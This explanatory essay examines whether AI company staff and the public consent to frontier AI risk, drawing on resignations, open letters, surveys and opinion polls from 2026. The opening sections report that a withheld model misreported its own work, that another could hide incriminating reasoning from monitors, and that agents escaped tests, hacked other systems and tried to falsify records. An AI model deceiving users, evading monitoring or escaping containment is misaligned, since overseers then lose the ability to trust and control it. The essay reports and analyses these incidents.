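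This is the clearest recent case of a frontier company finding a fault in a finished model and holding it back. OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so. It had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more would follow soon, as Israel National News reported in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It also plans to train later models from the same base, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the *Journal*'s report. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to hold the model back too.

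Outsiders could not check OpenAI's reason for cancelling the release, because it rests on Jain's description of internal tests. Reports of the decision mention no outside evaluator or published results. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, received more scrutiny. OpenAI published a system card describing the model's abilities and dangers, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, as Transformer reported. Companies usually publish less about a model when they cancel its release, so the public learns less about the models that most worried their developers.

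GPT-6 Astra also shows how much release decisions depend on where a company sets its safety thresholds. In August, OpenAI slowed the model's development because of its hacking abilities and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a frontier company had done so. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than earlier ones and could hide incriminating reasoning. Less than four weeks later, the company withheld the next version because it misled users. Both decisions may have been right, but without published thresholds nobody outside OpenAI can tell why the first model passed and the second failed.

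### Investigators with legal powers

Members of Congress have so far had to rely on letters, which OpenAI can answer selectively, but regulators can demand more. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

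The commission can subpoena records that METR had no right to see. But it is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which suits a case about misleading safety claims better than one about whether an experiment was too dangerous to run.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month because both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could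 act on the models that OpenAI sells but not on the unreleased one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

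## What researchers and employees think of the work

A company's records seldom show whether its staff accept the risks of what they are building. Testimony can give one person's reasons in detail. An open letter shows how many people will sign a particular text, and a survey can estimate how common a view is if a fair sample of people answers it.

### A resignation and two replies

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he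 hears them express fear in private.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues replied the same night. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

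The replies are good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic are afraid. They are weaker evidence that anyone is hiding that fear, since Hubinger and Marks wrote under their own names while still working there. Coxon did not name the people who soften their views, so nobody can compare their public statements with what he heard. Axios reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly "spooked" over months of conversations, but people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

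If Marks is right about seniority, Anthropic's leaders are more worried than their staff, whereas at NASA before the Challenger accident the engineers were far more worried than their managers. Warning Anthropic's leaders would not help much if they were already the most worried and carried on anyway. Marks was giving his impression, though, and both he and Hubinger work on safety, so their closest colleagues are probably more worried than the average employee.

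Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. He had been there for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared what would happen later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His testimony is mostly about what his colleagues believe and where he thinks the race will lead.

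He also contrasts his two employers in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. He says many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks, while Anthropic's staff understand them well but think they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly.

### Staff who find the warnings overblown

Several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence.

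The BBC's unnamed sources show that Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was too broad. But readers can't tell what jobs the sources had or how much they knew about the newest models, and a few interviews can't show which view is more common.

Two people in the BBC's report gave their names. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks extinction is certain, but Hubinger estimated only that the chance is more than 10%. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety research company this summer, said that people in the industry had discussed the idea for years and had not suddenly woken up afraid. That helps explain the laughter, but it does little to show that the warning is wrong.

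Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Coxon has partly conceded this point. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, he wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to work on explaining how AI would end humanity.

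Researchers can test some of the steps that might lead to extinction, though they can't test extinction itself in advance. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can escape a test, cooperate without permission and try to falsify records. It did not show that they could kill everyone, which would also require overcoming many physical obstacles. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest against precise percentages, and weaker against the claim that the companies are losing control of some of their systems.

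### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies knew much more about the dangers of their systems than they were required to disclose, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from disclosing the rest. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of these risks did not yet involve breaking any law.

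They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by taking away financial benefits that people have already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
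4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only other signatory still employed at a frontier company, gave his name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

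The letter's thirteen signatories were a tiny share of the workforce, but its argument did not depend on how many people signed. The best evidence it gave that staff were afraid to speak up was that OpenAI's current employees signed anonymously, although people can overestimate the danger of speaking. The following year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed whistleblower protection among the key ways to make the industry more transparent. The letter had asked for ways to raise concerns with both regulators and independent organisations, and California's SB 53 then met the request for regulators only.

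### What 1,386 signatures can show

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was much larger. Published on 28 July, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Its signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

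Many of the signatories lead the research that worries them. They include Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so employees who signed it were mostly agreeing with their employer. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on the first day (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may have feared their employers, and others may just have wanted to avoid public attention.

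Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote that she "+ 1385 others" had signed, and guessed that this was about 8 to 10% of all frontier company employees, as thezvi records. Her guess implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Andrew Trask compared an earlier count of signatories with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his figures:

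| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| Together | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Wang's guess looks too high. Even if all 1,386 signatories worked at these three companies, they would make up only 5.3% of the staff, and dozens of them worked at Meta or elsewhere. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, so the true staff totals may be lower and the signatories' share higher. But the letter lists DeepMind's people under "Google", along with engineers from other parts of the company, so DeepMind's real share is probably below 1.9%. Wang may have been thinking only of technical staff, but the signatories also include recruiters and salespeople.

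Whichever total is right, the letter can't show what most employees think. Someone who didn't sign may disagree with it, never have seen it, be afraid to sign or consider it too weak. By Trask's count, support could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%, assuming every signatory agreed with the letter. The letter also can't show that most employees disagree with their companies' plans, partly because so few signed and partly because two of the companies supported the request.

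The signatories also disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Coxon and Hubinger both signed, but six weeks later one resigned and the other stayed, so readers can infer little from a signature about whether a person accepts the risks of the job.

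Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the letter's wording was too soft. He suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while many signatories privately mean that AI could replace humanity. Thezvi, who supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous on purpose, because blunter wording would have put people off. The letter's wording is better evidence for Coxon's claim about softened language than Coxon's own word, since anyone can read the letter. But a text that more than a thousand people must agree on will be cautious anyway.

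Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, says that he signed the statement because he agreed with it and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said (O'Callahan 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He can vouch only for the people he knows, but he is better placed to judge them than critics who have never met them.

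### What AI researchers said when asked

A survey can avoid some of these problems because it also reaches people who would never sign a letter. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some of the researchers how likely further progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

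The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean. Other versions asked about people's inability to control advanced AI or limited the question to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording.

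Hubinger's estimate is therefore high but not eccentric, though the comparison isn't exact. He was estimating the chance that everybody dies within a decade, while the survey's first question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Someone could reasonably give a much higher answer to the survey question than to one about extinction by 2036.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later round of the survey, held in 2024. Its respondents had also published at leading venues, and the organisation sums up their views of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before companies said they might soon automate AI research, so their answers may be out of date.

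People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in the 2023 round by comparing how different groups responded. The check is useful but limited to characteristics the researchers know about, which don't include how worried the people who ignored the invitation were.

Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. An average of their guesses is good evidence of what the profession thinks, but much weaker evidence of the actual risk.

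These surveys are weak evidence of professional consent, mainly because they asked researchers who publish papers, many of whom have never worked at a frontier company. They also asked how likely a catastrophe is, but not whether respondents would accept that risk to build the technology. No published survey appears to have asked a random sample of frontier company employees both questions. An independent pollster could do so cheaply if the companies promised not to try to identify respondents.

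### "Others will build it anyway"

Anyone who thinks their work might kill everybody needs a very good reason to continue. The usual reason is that somebody less careful would otherwise build superintelligence first. This argument holds only if careful people reduce the danger by more than they add to it by speeding up the race.

Some invented numbers show how a small increase in risk from competition can outweigh the benefit of having a careful company compete. Suppose a reckless company has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 20%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it competes and wins half the time, the risk falls to 25%. But if competition also leaves both companies less time for testing, and this adds six percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 31%, so the careful company should have stayed out.

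The argument therefore holds when the careful company is much safer than its rivals, has a good chance of leading and does little to speed up AI development. Such a company may also do some good without leading, for example by publishing safety research that its rivals use. Outsiders can check that benefit more easily than they can check whether a company is as careful as it believes.

This reasoning gives some employees more reason to stay than others. If a safety researcher quits and the company hires someone worse, the product probably becomes more dangerous, but if a brilliant pretraining researcher quits, the replacement will probably make slower progress, which someone who fears the race should want. Coxon did pretraining, so the argument gave him less reason to stay than it gives Hubinger. A role in oversight is easier still to defend. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work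 at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's announcement. He wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

When every company reasons this way, each becomes one of the competitors that the others fear, and their shared belief that somebody will build superintelligence helps make it come true. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In this version, each of two companies does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing keeps it from losing to a rival that races and lets it beat one that slows down. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

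But the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma assumes that companies benefit from winning. A company that expects to lose control of superintelligence would gain nothing by building it first, and should want to slow down if it could be sure that the others would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which everyone can stop safely only if they trust one another or can check what the others are doing. If the executives' warnings are sincere, their situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and should be easier to escape.

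*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by senior people at four rival companies, asks for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together. Coxon is fairly optimistic about an agreement between American companies, and thinks the Hugging Face attack made one more feasible. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thinks might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He also told Axios that people use excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

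The argument that others would build it anyway has some force for now against one company stopping alone, since a rival could take the lead, but none against an agreement that everyone keeps. An employee who stays for that reason should therefore be pressing for such an agreement, and object if the company lobbies against one.

Some employees may not need the argument because they like the idea of machines taking over. In a podcast interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, the journalist Jasmine Sun described someone who worried more that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Sun doesn't think this view is common at AI companies. Anyone who holds it may sincerely consent to the work, but for a reason that most of the people at risk would reject.

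### Pay, shares and who is left to ask

Coxon gave up a lot of money by leaving Anthropic. Employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, and he left after four. The company was then weeks away from a share sale that could have valued it at $2 trillion. His sacrifice makes it hard to believe that he was advertising Anthropic, though it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

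It is harder to interpret the people who stayed. Someone who will soon receive valuable shares may be staying only for the shares. Researchers' willingness to take the money also can't show that the risk of their work is acceptable, because that risk falls on everybody. People can consent to dangerous work for high pay, but a deep-sea diver who does so is mostly risking their own life.

After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee suggested that he and his colleagues would gladly burn their equity. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* asked whether they would still do so when the share sale brought in billions. The question is reasonable, but burning equity is a poor test because one employee destroying a fortune probably wouldn't make humanity any safer. It would be more informative to see whether employees with large holdings support rules that would lower the value of their shares. Shares can also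 keep people quiet after they leave, which is why the first principle of the 2024 letter was that companies should not punish critics by withholding benefits they had earned.

People who leave one AI company sometimes continue the work at another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining about its safety culture, and later signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee of Anthropic. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he quit. Both moves showed what the men thought of OpenAI, but not that they objected to building frontier AI.

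Employees' views may also reflect who applies to each company and who gets hired. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the companies "recruit certain types of folks." If he is right about recruitment, some employees were already worried when they applied. This could partly explain why Anthropic, which has always advertised its concern about safety, had about three times OpenAI's share of signatories.

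Selection can also make a divided profession look united. Suppose 100 qualified researchers consider a job at a frontier company. Sixty refuse because they think the work is too dangerous, 40 accept, and four of those later resign for the same reason. A survey of current staff would show unanimous consent among the 36 who remain, although 64 of the original 100 had turned the job down or quit. A study of consent across the profession would have to include those 64.

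## What opinion polls show about public consent

AI company employees can resign if they find the risk unacceptable, but the rest of the public cannot opt out. No country has held a vote on superintelligence, so opinion polls are the most direct evidence of what people would agree to. In the three weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, at least six national polls asked Americans about AI.

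The polls vary in quality. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples of American adults and found more negative than positive views in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser left out polls of online panels that anyone can join. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%. YouGov, which polls for CBS News and *The Economist*, uses a panel that people sign up for, although it adjusts its results to match the population. Quinnipiac University calls random telephone numbers, so its results deserve somewhat more weight.

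### Fear for human survival

Between 24 and 27 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of these, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned and 25% had little or no concern.

On 13–15 September, Public First, a London research firm working for Politico, asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. In an earlier poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

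These results are compatible, because people can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. The 73% figure is good evidence that most Americans take the danger seriously, but not that most expect to die from it.

Changing the wording of a poll question doesn't always change the answer. In 2023, YouGov rewrote a question about AI ending humanity because the first version might have pushed people towards worry. The new version listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and did not assume that AI could end humanity. The results were almost identical.

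The fear did not seem to affect people's political priorities much, at least before September. Jain's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June, found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and included AI. Some may not have meant their answer seriously. Others may have thought they could do nothing about it, like Ron Theusch, a truck driver who told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

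Many people's main worry also differs from Coxon's. Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

### Slow down, pause or ban

Most of the autumn polls found more support for slowing AI than for continuing as now, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question. The table draws partly on *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), which presents the pollsters' wording side by side.

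| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | published 9 September | over 1,300 likely voters | Support for a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI research | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
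| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% go faster |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
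| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That matches CBS's own poll, in which only 12% chose to stop, but when Quinnipiac offered similar options about a week later, 30% did. Telephone interviewing may explain some of the gap, but Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" probably explains more. It implies that nobody has checked the systems yet, and it makes stopping temporary, which people who would never support ending AI research might well accept.

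Wording also largely explains the gap between Politico's 48% and Data for Progress's 68%. Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, described a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before. According to Common Dreams, the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

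Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on Politico's poll, says respondents could answer that AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the significant benefits. Another 22% said they didn't know. In Data for Progress's poll, only about 7% of the people who heard about the Sanders-Casar bill neither supported nor opposed it. Leaving out the undecided, support is 61% in Politico's poll and 73% in Data for Progress's, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

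The description of the bill probably explains much of the rest. It mentioned a regulator and a way for the pause to end, and people tend to agree with a proposal when nobody presents the case against it. It also combined two measures, so voters who wanted a temporary pause but not a permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The 68% fairly measures voters' first reaction to the bill, but support would probably fall once opponents campaigned. Politico's 48% is a better guide to how many people prefer a pause after hearing at least one argument on each side.

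Some poll questions are even harder to disagree with. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll covered by The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred fast progress despite possible errors. The 23% is surprisingly high, given that the alternative was getting AI right.

Pollsters get more useful answers when they ask people to make a trade-off. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. But nearly half of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 told Public First that the United States should not fall behind even if staying in front meant taking risks. In CBS's poll, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats.

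### Trust in the people in charge

Most Americans don't trust AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in the companies' leaders, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. People who think AI is dangerous might still accept it if they trusted the companies.

Distrust extends to the executives who talk most about safety. In a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab, most of the 1,088 respondents did not trust any of nine industry leaders to act responsibly, according to bb.lv's *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (2026), a Russian-language report from August. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 65% distrusting him. About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, and roughly the same share distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Amodei's years of public warnings had evidently not made him more trusted than Pichai, who warns much less, though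 many respondents may not have known much about either man.

Public First asked whether employees at AI companies who said "AI will kill us all" meant it or were promoting their products, as critics claim. In all six countries where it asked, people leaned towards thinking the employees were sincere, although Trump voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to suspect marketing.

Respondents mostly want somebody outside the companies to set the rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. But in the CNBC poll, only 36% said an independent expert body should make the rules for AI. The most likely explanation is that CNBC's respondents had to choose between several rule-makers, whereas Quinnipiac's could approve of independent standards without deciding who should write them.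 People may therefore agree less about oversight than the 86% figure suggests.

The polls show little sign that the public would accept self-regulation, however. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The White House Accord, which six companies signed the day after AP-NORC finished interviewing, leaves most of that work to the companies.

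### Did the September warnings change opinion?

In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollster began asking in March. The September poll ended twelve days after Coxon's resignation, and 69% of respondents had followed the news about calls for a slowdown, so the rise might look like an effect of the warnings.

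But a rise of three points could easily be chance. Every sample differs a little from the population, and a comparison between two samples contains both errors. If the August poll also had 1,277 respondents, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038

The margin of error on the change is 3.8 percentage points, more than the reported rise. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a three-point change to exceed the margin, and rather more to allow for how pollsters weight their results. Opinion may have shifted by three points, but these polls are too small to show it.

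Answers to Quinnipiac's long-running question show no sign of a shift either. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in late September, after the warnings. The difference is well within the margin of error.

Opposition to a new AI data centre nearby grew from 65% to 72% between Quinnipiac's two polls, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a Korean report based on Bloomberg's coverage. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably has more to do with electricity prices and jobs than with extinction, so it is weak evidence that the warnings worked.

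Views on the pace of AI also look similar before and after. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, close to AP-NORC's 64% in September. The comparison may even hide a small fall, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost all of AP-NORC's gave a view.

YouGov has reported more change in opinion. The title of its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) sums up the results of a poll taken on 18–21 September. The longest comparison goes back to 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures for September 2026 at 61% and 44%. This comparison shows that the issue has become partisan, but it spans three years and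 can't isolate the change in a single month. Trump called the September warnings a hoax, which may have offset their effect on his supporters.

The simplest explanation for the small changes is that most people were already worried. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, as Reason reported. That summer, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers could prove AI safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause and the wording of its question favoured one, but the survey took place almost a year before Coxon resigned.

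The polls therefore offer little support for the idea that executives and former employees frightened a calm public in September 2026. They also can't rule out that the warnings had some effect, because AI agents' attacks on other companies were in the news at the same time. Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of the news by showing the warning to some people and not to others.

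### Outside the United States

Public First found similar views in other Western countries. It polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety.

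Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup said that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he had not yet seen results for Germany or France (Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). He also suggested that when people are already under stress, their mood may affect how they answer questions about AI.

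Gallup asked how people feel about AI, which for most of them means the tools they know, so someone in Nairobi or Jakarta can be pleased with a chatbot and have no view on superintelligence. The survey is still a good reason not to treat American polls as world opinion. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its makers would need agreement from people in all these countries, and pollsters have barely asked most of them about that risk.

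*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer about AI's merits or said they didn't know, so a government would have little basis for claiming either their consent or their refusal.

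### Does using a chatbot count as consent?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI by choice, which could suggest that they accept it whatever they tell pollsters, since behavior is often better evidence than stated opinion. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A ban on existing products would take away something they value.

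Most Americans who use AI do not expect it to be good for the country. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 83% of Americans had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Only 17% of all respondents thought it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. Even if everyone in that 17% was a user, they would make up only about a fifth of users.

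Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, thinks the fear will fade as more people try AI. He pointed out that in five of the six countries Politico polled, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and said people had come to fear it before having much experience of it. Gallup's international survey partly supports him, because frequent users tended to trust AI more and worry less. Diego-Rosell cautioned that nobody knows whether using AI makes people trust it or the reverse.

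Chilson's prediction has so far not come true in the United States, where fear of AI has grown along with experience of it. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that in the year to March 2026, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to more than half, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Young adults, who have taken to AI readily, have turned against it fastest. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

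Use is poor evidence of consent for other reasons too. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed that its maker may build a much more powerful system later. Some people use AI because their employer expects it, and others because a company has added it to their email or search engine. The risk also falls on people who never use AI. Heavy use can show at most that many people want to keep the AI they already have.

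### Consent with conditions

Many Americans do not reject AI outright. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. Together with the demand for independent standards, these results suggest that many people would accept AI under conditions that the companies have not yet met.

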